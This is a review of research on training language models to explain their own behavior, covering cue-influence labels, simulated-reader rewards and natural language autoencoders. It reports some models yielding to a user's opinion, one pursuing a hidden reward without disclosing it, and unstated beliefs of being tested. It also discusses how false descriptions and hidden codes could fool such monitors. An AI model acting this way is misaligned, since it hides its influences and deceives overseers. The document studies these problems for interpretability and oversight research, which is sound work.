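One experiment tested *privileged access*, the hypothesis that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. Several models learned to describe the features of the same target, Llama-3.1-8B, and received each feature as a vector in place of a word. A language model then judged how well each explainer's descriptions of 1,550 new features matched the catalog. The second column of scores measures how well descriptions of whole activations, which were not in the training data, predict where the activation pattern occurs.

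| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation layer trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

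The target learned to do more than copy descriptions from its training set. It described its own features much better than the method in the last row, which copies the description of the nearest feature in that set. Li and colleagues report that the target needed only 0.8% of the training data to do as well as that method did with all of it.

The evidence for privileged access is weaker. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did about as well as the target. Li and colleagues also found that explainers do better the more they resemble the target. The 70-billion-parameter model did worse, but it needed an extra layer to translate the target's vectors into its own format. Training that layer in advance to align the two models' activations raised the larger model's score from 63.9 to 74.1. Much of the disadvantage of explaining a different model here therefore comes from difficulty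 reading its vectors, a problem that closely related models don't have.

### Explaining a model that keeps changing

In these experiments, the target model stayed fixed while a copy of it learned to explain the target's behavior, so the copy was explaining how it behaved before this training. A developer would usually want a single model that both answers and explains. But training a model on explanations can change how it answers, and then the labels describe behavior the model no longer shows.

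Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, a paper that shares three authors with the previous one, studied what happens to the explanations in that case. Their loss is

L = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

where M₀ is the model before training and M is the model during training. The first term is the usual word-by-word loss for giving the explanation label e in reply to a question q. The second is a *behavioral regularizer*, which discourages the model from changing its answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if M gives each answer y to a prompt x the same probability as M₀ did, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

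The regularizer reduces the drift in behavior without eliminating it. Where an answer has drifted, there are two candidates for the correct explanation.

| | Answer with "Hint: A" | Answer without the hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A | B | Would change to B |
| After training | B | B | Would not change |

All the labels used in training come from the model before training. Guo and colleagues found that the model's explanations usually matched its behavior after training. They call this *introspective coupling*. A model that had only learned to reproduce the labels would keep explaining its old behavior.

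Each of the three tasks had its own copy of Qwen3-8B, which was trained on that task and tested on new examples. The last column covers only the examples where the old and new behavior call for different explanations.

| Task | Cue that the program removes | Explanations that follow current behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | A hint such as "Hint: A" | 79% |
| Judging who is in the wrong in a personal story | An instruction that presents the story as a Reddit post | 82% |
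| Complying with or refusing a request | A description of the user's role, such as sex-education teacher | 63% |

Refusals are harder because the model has to anticipate how another language model will judge a whole response, rather than predict a single letter. Without training, the base model did poorly on all of these tasks, giving the right explanation only 14 to 18% of the time even with examples in the prompt.

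Without the regularizer (λ = 0), the explanations instead matched the old behavior better than the new. Behavior also drifted much further. During training on the hint task, the model gave the same two answers as the original for about 54% of examples, compared with about 86% with the regularizer. Coupling appeared with λ as low as 0.005, so a weak regularizer was enough.

### Which way the influence runs

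Explanations and behavior could also come to match because the behavior shifts toward the explanations. In a similar case, learning to explain choices by texture made Lampinen and colleagues' agents choose by texture. The coupling result alone doesn't rule this out.

Guo and colleagues' next experiments give stronger evidence on this question, because they trained the model on new behavior without training it to explain that behavior. They wrote nonsense questions about fictitious things, in the same format as the real questions, and trained the model on answers to them. They trained it to give explanations only for the real questions. Afterwards it correctly explained how the hint affected its answers to 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on. A model with the same explanation training but no training on the nonsense questions predicted those effects no better than chance.

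The trained model also scored 79.8% on nonsense questions it had never seen. This score is less impressive than it looks because the model's answers to these questions were close to random and it tended to follow the hint. But the model still had to name the answer it would give without the hint, which the comparison model could not do.

Other experiments combined explanation training with more ordinary further training, on data such as chat logs, web text and a set of warm, empathetic replies that makes models more inclined to agree with users. Each time, the model's behavior changed and its explanations changed accordingly. A developer could use these explanations to notice unintended effects of training without making new labels after each round.

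### How accurate the labels have to be

Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling depends on how often the labels agree with the model's current behavior. To test this, they made new labels at every training step. A chosen share of them matched what the model did then, and the rest were random wrong explanations. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct. At 60% or below, the model's explanations stopped matching either the old or the new behavior.

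When 60% of the labels are right and the errors are random, the right explanation is still the most common one for each kind of case, so a lack of information in the labels doesn't explain this collapse. The threshold must therefore depend on how this model learns under these settings, and there is little reason to expect the same threshold with other models or settings.

Another of their experiments fits poorly with a threshold of 0.7. They replaced Qwen's labels with ones measured on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with Qwen's for only 53% of examples. Qwen's behavior hardly moved toward Llama's, so Llama's labels probably matched Qwen's behavior during training only a little more than half the time. Qwen's explanations still described its own behavior better than they described Llama's. The results may differ because Llama's labels are wrong about Qwen in consistent ways, whereas the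 random errors changed at every step. The learning rate in the random-error experiment was also five times as high.

Qwen explained its current behavior correctly in 88% of cases when trained on its own labels, compared with 69% when trained on Llama's. A developer could perhaps reuse labels from a similar model, but would get worse explanations.

Guo and colleagues also report two results that count against their account. Raising the learning rate made the model drift further from the behavior in its labels, which should have weakened coupling. Instead, the gap between the two scores widened, although both scores fell. They then tried LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources than full training and adjusts a small number of extra weights. A setting called the rank determines how many. They found no coupling at ranks up to 80, even though behavior drifted less than in full training. They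 conclude that agreement between labels and behavior is only one of the causes of coupling.

The method also needs examples where the cue matters and others where it doesn't. The model in the refusal task almost never switched to refusing when the role was removed, so it never learned to predict those switches. Finally, each model learned about only one type of cue, so these experiments don't show whether one model could learn to explain many aspects of its behavior.

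### Do the answer and the explanation share a computation?

Coupling would be easy to understand if some of the same components computed the model's explanations and its answers. Guo and colleagues looked for such shared components with activation patching. They took pairs of prompts with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one prompt but not the other. They copied activations from one prompt to the other, one layer and position at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the answer and the explanation.

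The two effects were strongly correlated (r = 0.89) in the model trained with the regularizer, so activations that mattered for the answer usually mattered for the explanation too. The correlation was 0.53 without the regularizer and 0.20 before any explanation training. These comparisons matter because the words of the hint would probably affect both outputs somewhat in any model.

However, this test used the answer the model gives with the hint, while the explanation has to state the answer it would give without the hint. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test with the no-hint answer, the effects were about half as large. They correlated with the explanation only when activations were copied from a prompt where the answer would change to one where it wouldn't. Guo and colleagues don't explain why the direction mattered. The second test was also noisier, because the copied positions no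 longer contained the same words. The patching results suggest that some computation is shared, but the evidence is weakest for the no-hint answer, which the explanation has to state.

### Can labels be computed once and reused?

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite premise in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, published a month later. They argue that labels "cannot be pre-computed once and reused across models or training steps" because whether an explanation is faithful depends on the decisions of a particular model at a particular time. They therefore use reinforcement learning, where the reward can be computed from the model's own behavior during training.

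In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model chooses "to be helpful" as the reason. With the word "secretly" inserted, it might choose "to take credit" instead. The model then writes an explanation for its second choice. It earns a reward of 1 if the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed its choice, or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. In other examples, the insertion is an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A."

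Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their decision. They scored both methods by the correlation between what changed the decision and what the model reported. A score of 0 means the reports are uninformative, and 1 means they are always right.

| Model and insertion | Yes-or-no question, before training | Yes-or-no question, after training | Mentions in explanations, after reinforcement learning |
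|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random word | −0.013 | 0.537 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.110 | 0.552 | 0.404 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, user's opinion | 0.036 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 0.032 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

A correlation of 0.664 corresponds to about 83% correct reports if half the insertions matter and the model reports that half of them do. But in the opinion experiments, the last two columns are identical to three decimal places for both models. The columns come from different training methods and different tests, so this is probably a copying error, and one of the two sets of results may be wrong.

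Models trained on the yes-or-no question could detect an influence when asked about it, but they still failed to mention influential words when they wrote explanations. Reinforcement learning on mentions transferred to new datasets, with a score of up to 0.691. It transferred poorly between types of insertion, where the best score was 0.178, for a Llama model that had trained on random words and then explained its reactions to opinions.

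Cheah and colleagues didn't compare fixed labels with fresh ones, so they didn't test whether old labels can be reused, although the two papers appear to disagree about this. They say they took their influence labels from the initial model and didn't update them, but another passage describes new decisions at each step. They acknowledge that the labels may have become outdated, and they name fully updated labels as the next step for research. They also didn't measure how much the models' decisions changed.

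It is also unclear what the paper's scores measure. One part says the evaluation uses the trained model's current decisions, and another says it uses decisions collected before training. If the second description is right, a high score means the explanations fit the model as it was before training, which Guo and colleagues distinguish from a good self-explanation.

The premise is correct as a definition, because an old label can be wrong about the current model. But the coupling experiments are evidence that old labels can still work for training if the model's behavior stays close enough to them. Guo and colleagues asked directly about a named cue, while Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning an influence in an ordinary explanation, so it is still unclear whether fixed labels are enough to teach disclosure. Mentions are also a crude measure, since the program looks only for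 forms of the inserted word. An explanation that mentions "secretly" counts even if it doesn't say that the word changed the decision.

### The most influential word as a label

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, provide some independent evidence that fixed labels can improve explanations of current behavior. Their program searches for the cue instead of starting from a known one. It replaces each word w of a text x with "[REDACTED]" in turn and measures how much the probability of the predicted class ŷ falls:

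I(w | x) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

The word with the largest fall becomes the label, which would be "hate" in "I hate waking up early". The researchers trained Tulu-2 models to explain themselves in one of three styles, by listing the most important word, blanking it out, or changing it so that the prediction flips ("I love waking up early"). An explanation passes the test if making the corresponding edit changes the model's prediction. The table gives the pass rates for classifying the sentiment of tweets.

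| Model and style | Training labels | Explanations before training | Explanations after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, list the word | 34.2% | 12.0% | 30.0% |
| 7B, blank it out | 34.2% | 10.2% | 27.1% |
| 7B, change it | 33.1% | 17.3% | 24.1% |
| 13B, list the word | 30.4% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| 13B, blank it out | 30.4% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| 13B, change it | 43.5% | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The models' pass rates are low, but about two thirds of the labels also fail the test. There are only two classes, so if blanking any single word flips the prediction, blanking the most influential one does. This means that no single word would have passed for most tweets. The label pass rates are therefore roughly the highest possible scores for the first two styles, and the models came fairly close to them when listing words. Changing a word has no such limit because a better replacement than the label's may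 exist, and the 13B model easily outperformed its own labels in this style.

The pass rate rose in 15 of 18 comparisons across both models, all three styles and two further tasks, and fell in the other three. Training on the correct classes instead of explanations helped little or made the explanations worse. Models trained to list a word also became better at blanking it out or changing it. Training on tweets raised the pass rate for listing words by 7.2 percentage points on pairs of sentences and 4.4 points on news articles. The other two styles transferred poorly between tasks.

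The labels came from the models before training, but the test used their predictions after training. Doi and colleagues mixed in some of the models' original training data to prevent forgetting, which may have limited drift much like Guo and colleagues' regularizer. The gains may still reflect better knowledge of which words usually matter rather than knowledge specific to the model. A reader who had never seen the model would also guess that "hate" matters in a negative tweet, and Doi and colleagues didn't train a second model to predict the same words for comparison.

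### Counterfactual experiments on everyday prompts

In all these studies, the researchers chose the type of cue in advance, so a model could do well by learning how it reacts to that one type. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tried to collect labels about a much wider range of behavior. They note that a training method by Hase and Potts gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

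The CHIVE pipeline starts from real conversations between users and chatbots. It runs a model many times on each prompt, and an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior. One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite its name, `max` isn't the largest number the function can return, because the code adds `min` to the result. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. To find out why, the investigator edited the prompt. When it renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

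Each edit becomes a yes-or-no question about whether it would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The label is "yes" if the measured change was at least 50 points and "no" if it was at most 15. Edits in between are left out. The "no" cases are not obvious, because they come from explanations that the investigator considered plausible enough to test. The label depends on the measured rates, not on the investigator's opinion about the cause. About 28,000 investigations for one training set cost $26,000.

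Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model ran its own investigations, so its training data didn't depend on help from a stronger model. Both models became substantially better at predicting the effects of edits on new conversations. They also improved on conversations from an automated tool that tests models in risky scenarios, and on planted hints, although they had trained on neither. Earlier studies found much narrower transfer.

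The researchers also gave the same transcripts and questions to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training on these models and no access to their internals. The trained models only roughly matched it, with AUCs on new investigations never more than 0.03 apart. Training had brought the models up to about the level of a capable outsider, so the result can't show that they used anything an outsider lacks.

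### The evidence on privileged access

The standard test for privileged access compares a model trained on data about itself with a different model trained on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training each to predict its own behavior and, in a separate run, the other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

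The coupling experiments support the opposite conclusion. Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the behavior and explanation labels of the model that had already been through explanation training. The copy explained that model's behavior correctly in 78.5% of cases, while the model explained its own behavior correctly in about 88%. The copy had the advantage of labels that described the model's current behavior, whereas the model itself had trained only on labels from before its behavior changed.

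The two results are easier to reconcile if the model answers the question "Would your answer change?" partly by working out its answer without the hint and comparing it with its answer with the hint. This requires no information about its own mechanism. If training changes how the model answers, its explanation would change in the same way, which is what Guo and colleagues observed. This would also explain the results on the nonsense questions, since a model that has never learned the made-up answers can't work them out.

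On this account, a close relative of the model should explain it nearly as well as the model itself does, as Llama-3-8B did with Llama-3.1-8B's features, and should go wrong mainly where the two behave differently. Consistent with this, the fresh copy of Qwen3-8B matched its own behavior better than that of the model it was trained to explain. A model would still have a real advantage in explaining itself, but the advantage would come from similarity rather than special access to its own workings.

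The type of question matters too. To explain the effect of a hint, a model has to name the exact answer it would otherwise give, and another model may well give a different one. The questions from everyday prompts ask only whether an edit has a large effect, and general knowledge of language models helps a lot in answering them. With Gemma as the target, Opus 4.8 reached an AUC of 0.81 from the transcript alone, and tools that read Gemma's activations didn't improve on this. The training method may also matter. Karvonen and colleagues used rank-64 LoRA for their main Qwen3-8B model, and Guo and colleagues found no coupling at that rank in their task.

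Earlier evidence is also divided. Guo and colleagues cite *Looking Inward*, a 2024 study by Binder, Chua and colleagues, as support for privileged access, whereas Karvonen and colleagues list it as a negative result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists privileged access among the core hypotheses of research on neural networks' internals. The best-supported version so far is that a model has an advantage in predicting its own specific answers, though a sufficiently similar model may share most of that advantage. None of these experiments shows that a model can observe why it gave an answer.

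### Predicting a change and explaining it

A label of this kind can't reveal a cause nobody thought to ask about. Doi and colleagues' search over words avoids this problem for single words, but not for combinations of words or for patterns that no particular word expresses.

Removing a cue can also fail to reveal its influence when another cause is enough to produce the same answer. For example, if a model would choose B from memory even without the hint, the label is "would not change", no matter how much the hint affected the computation.

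Learning to predict its own behavior doesn't necessarily teach a model to explain it. Gemma could learn that renaming `max` and `min` would correct its mistake, but still be unable to report that it had relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. The explanation is more useful than the prediction because it suggests other code that might cause the same error.

The investigator in CHIVE wrote explanations like this, and Karvonen and colleagues also tried training on them. They treated the explanations as uncertain, since many were probably partly wrong or left out important causes. With planted hints, the 397B model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the hint rose from 59% to 68%, while the 8B model didn't improve. For everyday prompts, the researchers gave the trained models' explanations to other language models, which had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations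 helped weak models but misled strong ones, because they often contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behavior, many of which were false.

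## Rewarding explanations that help a simulated reader

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations by having other language models use them to predict the effects of edits. The results of such tests can also be used for training, which removes the need for a program that supplies target explanations. The model writes an explanation, a second model (the *simulated reader*) uses it to predict what the first will do, and the first model is rewarded if the prediction is correct.

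### Simulatability and the trivial solution

A model is *simulatable* to the extent that an observer, human or machine, can predict its outputs. An explanation helps with this if it makes the observer's predictions more accurate. For example, if a reader correctly predicts 70 of a network's 100 loan decisions from the applications alone, and 90 when also given explanations, the explanations raise the reader's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

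A network could score very well on this measure with useless explanations. If it explained every refusal with "This application should be refused", the reader would predict every refusal but learn nothing about the reasons. But good explanations also tend to reveal the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that people's explanations reveal it about 85% of the time for CommonsenseQA and 97% for e-SNLI. They call this *leakage*, which here means only that the explanation reveals the output, whereas in concept bottlenecks it refers to hidden signals.

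To correct for leakage, they have the reader predict each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation leaks if the reader can predict the output correctly from it alone. They then measure how much adding the explanation to the input improves accuracy, separately for examples with leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two gains with equal weight. The following example uses invented numbers.

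| Explanations | Number | Correct from input alone | Correct from input and explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 63 (70%) | 90 (100%) | +30 |
| Not leaking | 10 | 7 (70%) | 6 (60%) | −10 |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 96 (96%) | +26 |

The leakage-adjusted score is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points, well below the unadjusted gain of 26. But an explanation that merely restates the answer still gets full credit within its own group. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022) object in *Evaluating Explanations* that the score can be high when all explanations but one leak trivially. In the invented case, with 99 such explanations and a gain of 30 points among them, the score would be 65 if the remaining explanation corrected the reader's prediction and −35 if it made a correct prediction wrong.

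Hase and colleagues used the score to compare several ways of training T5, a pretrained language model, on human-written explanations. The table shows their results on CommonsenseQA. When the explanations came from people, the reader predicted people's answers.

| Source of the explanation | Reader's accuracy | Adjusted score (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 (±3.8) |
| Joint model, explains without using its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 (±3.6) |
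| Joint model, explains its chosen answer | 92.3% | −1.3 (±4.0) |
| Separate explainer, writes before the answer | 82.2% | 3.8 (±1.8) |
| Separate explainer, writes one explanation per option | 88.5% | 10.3 (±3.4) |

The joint model that explained its chosen answer gave the reader the highest accuracy, but its adjusted score was about zero. Word overlap with human explanations, the usual measure at the time, was unrelated to the adjusted score.

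### Explainer and reader as players in one game

Hase and colleagues then trained a joint model and a reader together. The reader learned to predict the model's output ŷ from the input x and the explanation e. In one version, the model learned by reinforcement, with the reward

r = α · p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) · p(ŷ | e)

where p is the probability the reader gives to the model's actual output. The second term penalizes leakage. With α at 0.5, an explanation that restates the answer brings both probabilities close to 1 and earns about 0. An explanation that gives the reader a probability of 0.9 with the input and 0.5 without it earns 0.2.

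The gains were small. Reinforcement learning was unstable, so its results may be unreliable. The other version, which approximates the gradient through the words of the explanation, reduced leakage on CommonsenseQA from 86% to 75% for the model that explained its chosen answer. Only one of the four changes in adjusted score was statistically significant, an improvement from −15.8 to −10.1 on e-SNLI, where the score remained negative. The models also trained on human explanations throughout, so the reward only supplemented those labels.

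Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage by taking the explanations away before the test. A student model trains on a teacher model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts the teacher's outputs from new inputs alone. An explanation that only restates the answer is useless because the student already has the teacher's answers in training. To confirm this, they marked the first words of each positive movie review and the next few words of each negative one, so that the position of the marks revealed the label perfectly. Students trained with these marks did no better than students without explanations, but marks based on the teacher's attention weights improved some students' accuracy by up to 7 points.

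*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) turned this test into a training objective. Its method adjusts explanations so that student models that learn from them simulate the teacher model better. It outperformed earlier ways of producing explanations on three language and vision tasks.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Asking the reader about a different input also makes restating less useful. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) applied this to the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They trained models on two kinds of changed question in separate experiments.

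In the first, a program adds a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer key. The reader sees the question with the cue, the model's trace and its answer, and has to predict the model's answer without the cue. If the trace attributes the answer to the cue, the reader expects a different answer without it. That prediction is wrong when the cue had no effect, so a model can't succeed by always attributing its answer to the cue. Every question has only two options, so the reader also knows what a different answer would be.

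In the second, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the model and the reader disagreed about the right answer, so the reader can't succeed by giving its own answer and has to rely on the trace.

When the reader predicts wrongly, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its trace until the reader succeeds. The successful trace r⁺ and the failed trace r⁻ then enter the loss

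L = −R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

where x is the original question and y the answer that came with the trace. The first term makes the successful trace more likely and the second makes the failed one less likely. The weight R depends on whether the trace helped or misled the reader, compared with seeing the answer alone. Hase and Potts also train on the model's own answers to the changed questions, which keeps those answers from drifting, much like Guo and colleagues' regularizer.

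For cues, Hase and Potts prompt the model to state the influence explicitly when it rewrites an explanation, so they supply part of the content. The simulated reader's verdict then determines whether the rewrite is accepted. They compared this method with reinforcement learning from the reader's verdicts alone. On cues absent from training, the method with rewriting scored 81%, while pure reinforcement learning leveled off at about 67%. Pure reinforcement learning also took more than five times as long to reach comparable results on the training cues.

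This score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the reader detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it recognizes as uninfluenced. Most answers don't depend on a cue, so a reader that never suspected one would often be right, but it would score zero.

### Where the gains stop

On sentence pairs, the reader detected 12% of the cue-influenced answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Across four datasets, the score rose by 31 to 48 points. The score of a reader who saw only the answers hardly changed, so the improvement came from the traces.

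One question describes a woman who ate the donut her husband was saving, and asks whether this was morally unacceptable. The user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model answered "no" and briefly argued that the offense was minor. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate and said it would normally answer "yes", but that it would adjust its response "to align with your perspective", and it still answered "no". Hase and Potts reward the model for disclosing an influence, whether or not it should have yielded to that influence.

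The training carried over to new cues and new datasets, but other changes made much more difference.

| What the reader has to predict | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Effect of a cue for an option (Qwen3-235B) | Score rises from 34% to 72% |
| Effect of a cue against an option (Qwen3-235B) | Score rises from 53% to 57% |
| Answer to a related question (gpt-oss-120b, sentence pairs) | Accuracy rises by about 2 points |
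| Answer to a related question (gpt-oss-120b, MMLU exam questions) | No improvement |

A cue against an option could be a comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts suspect that language models' difficulty with negation explains the result. The result also suggests that the models learned to report one kind of influence but not influences in general.

The small gain on related questions comes partly from changes in the model's answers. On two of the four datasets, a reader who saw only the answers also improved, which suggests that the answers had become more consistent but the traces had not become more informative. Training on cues did not help with related questions, or vice versa.

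### Predicting behavior without naming its cause

A reader can also predict well from an explanation that gives the wrong cause. Suppose a bank's network refuses everyone from one postcode and approves everyone else. Of 100 applicants, 50 live in that postcode, and 45 of them have low salaries, compared with 5 of the other 50. The network's explanation for each refusal is "insufficient salary". A reader who believes this will predict refusal for low salaries and approval for high ones, and be correct for 90 of the 100 applicants. Only a counterfactual test that changes the salary or the postcode alone would expose the error.

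Removing a cue is this kind of test because it changes only the suspected cause. Related questions usually differ in many ways, so an explanation can help the simulated reader just by giving useful information about the subject.

Hong and Roth found signs of this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), which compared different types of explanation. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The reader, GPT-5-mini, saw one question, the model's answer and an explanation, and had to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Some explanations were the model's own, while others put the results of an attribution method into words, as in "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each type added to the reader's accuracy.

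| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's reason, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Reasoning written before the answer helped the reader by far the most. But when Hong and Roth gave the reader Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other two models, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the reader concluded that the model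 would decline to say when the Eastern one was founded. That fact would help the reader predict any competent model, and it reveals little about how this one works.

The ranking also depends on how the explanations are tested. Hong and Roth repeated the comparison with students that train on explanations but don't see them afterwards, as in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. Reasoning before the answer was the only type that consistently helped these students. The attribution explanations that had helped GPT-5-mini most did not reliably help them.

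### Recovering an activation from its description

A reader can also try to recover the model's internal state instead of its output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model for this. The *verbalizer* receives an activation vector h from the original model, in place of a word, and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* receives only this description z and has to produce the vector again. Both train to reduce the squared error

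L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for a smaller error. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the company's summary of the work, gives the reason for this roundabout method: nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes of the text the model was reading. They measure reconstruction by the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. This share was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after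 reinforcement learning.

Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, so the two copies were probably not using a code hidden in the wording. Editing a description could also change the model's behavior. In one experiment, a system prompt offered Claude Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions to activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the original behavior was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through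 the public version of the model.

Descriptions indicating that the model believed it was being tested were more common on safety and capability tests than in ordinary use. Making test prompts more realistic never made these descriptions more common. On 7 of 16 tests, they appeared in more than 5% of transcripts even though the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

Individual claims are much less reliable. Descriptions often include names or quotations that aren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes, especially ones that recur over several words, and confirming them by other methods. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while reconstruction kept improving.

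### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent 2026 test, shows how much the two can differ. The researchers trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B and varied the summaries used in the first stage. In one version, they asked Claude for false statements related to the text. Another language model then judged how many of the verbalizer's claims fit the text.

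| Summaries in the first stage | Variance explained, after first stage | Variance explained, at the end | Claims that fit, after first stage | Claims that fit, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder trained on false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the other autoencoder, even though its descriptions contained hardly any true claims. Reinforcement learning removed useless content. When every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. But a false claim can be useful to the reconstructor. If a verbalizer always wrote "cat" for texts about dogs and "dog" for texts about cats, a reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to swap them back. Translating the descriptions into French would preserve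 the swap, so the checks for hidden codes would miss it.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and that word matters a great deal. An autoencoder whose first stage used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached 0.67. The experiment also used a small model and less data than the original. By the same test, 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were plausible, although its reconstructions were worse than Qwen's.

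Hase and Potts's reader is less prone to this problem because it isn't trained on the traces, so it has to interpret "I will adjust my response" in its ordinary sense. A model could still learn phrases that happen to work on one reader, which is a reason to test the traces on other readers.

### Simulated readers and people

The reward is a stand-in for human understanding only if explanations that help the simulated reader also help people. Hase and colleagues checked this by taking the simulated reader's place. Three of them made predictions for 600 examples, some with human explanations and some with explanations from one of their models.

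| Effect on the simulated reader | Examples | Helped the human reader | No difference | Misled the human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 159 | 50 | 104 | 5 |
| No difference | 356 | 49 | 278 | 29 |
| Misled | 85 | 6 | 56 | 23 |

Of the 159 explanations that helped the simulated reader, 50 (31%) also helped a person, compared with 14% of those that made no difference to the simulated reader. Helping one was only moderately correlated with helping the other (0.29). Often the person could predict the answer without the explanation. Models and people were also each better at predicting their own kind, by about 13 points on average. A simulated reader may pick up patterns in a model's explanations that people miss, but it had also trained on the model's outputs, while the human readers had no practice.

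Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations weren't clearly related to the adjusted score. The ratings were most closely related to leakage, so people tended to prefer explanations that gave away the answer.

Pruthi and colleagues found that simulated students learned more from attention weights than from LIME, and they ran a similar test with people. Thirty crowd workers each saw 60 movie reviews, 40 of them with words marked to explain the model's verdict, and predicted the verdict for the other 20. The workers were right 69% of the time after seeing attention weights, 68% after LIME, and 75% after words marked at random. With ten people per group, none of these differences was statistically significant, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the ranking from simulated students.

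The 2026 experiments on language models' reasoning used other language models as readers, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely those readers' predictions match people's. A plain admission like the one in the donut case would probably help a person too, but the longer and more technical a trace is, the less likely a person is to get as much from it as a language model does.
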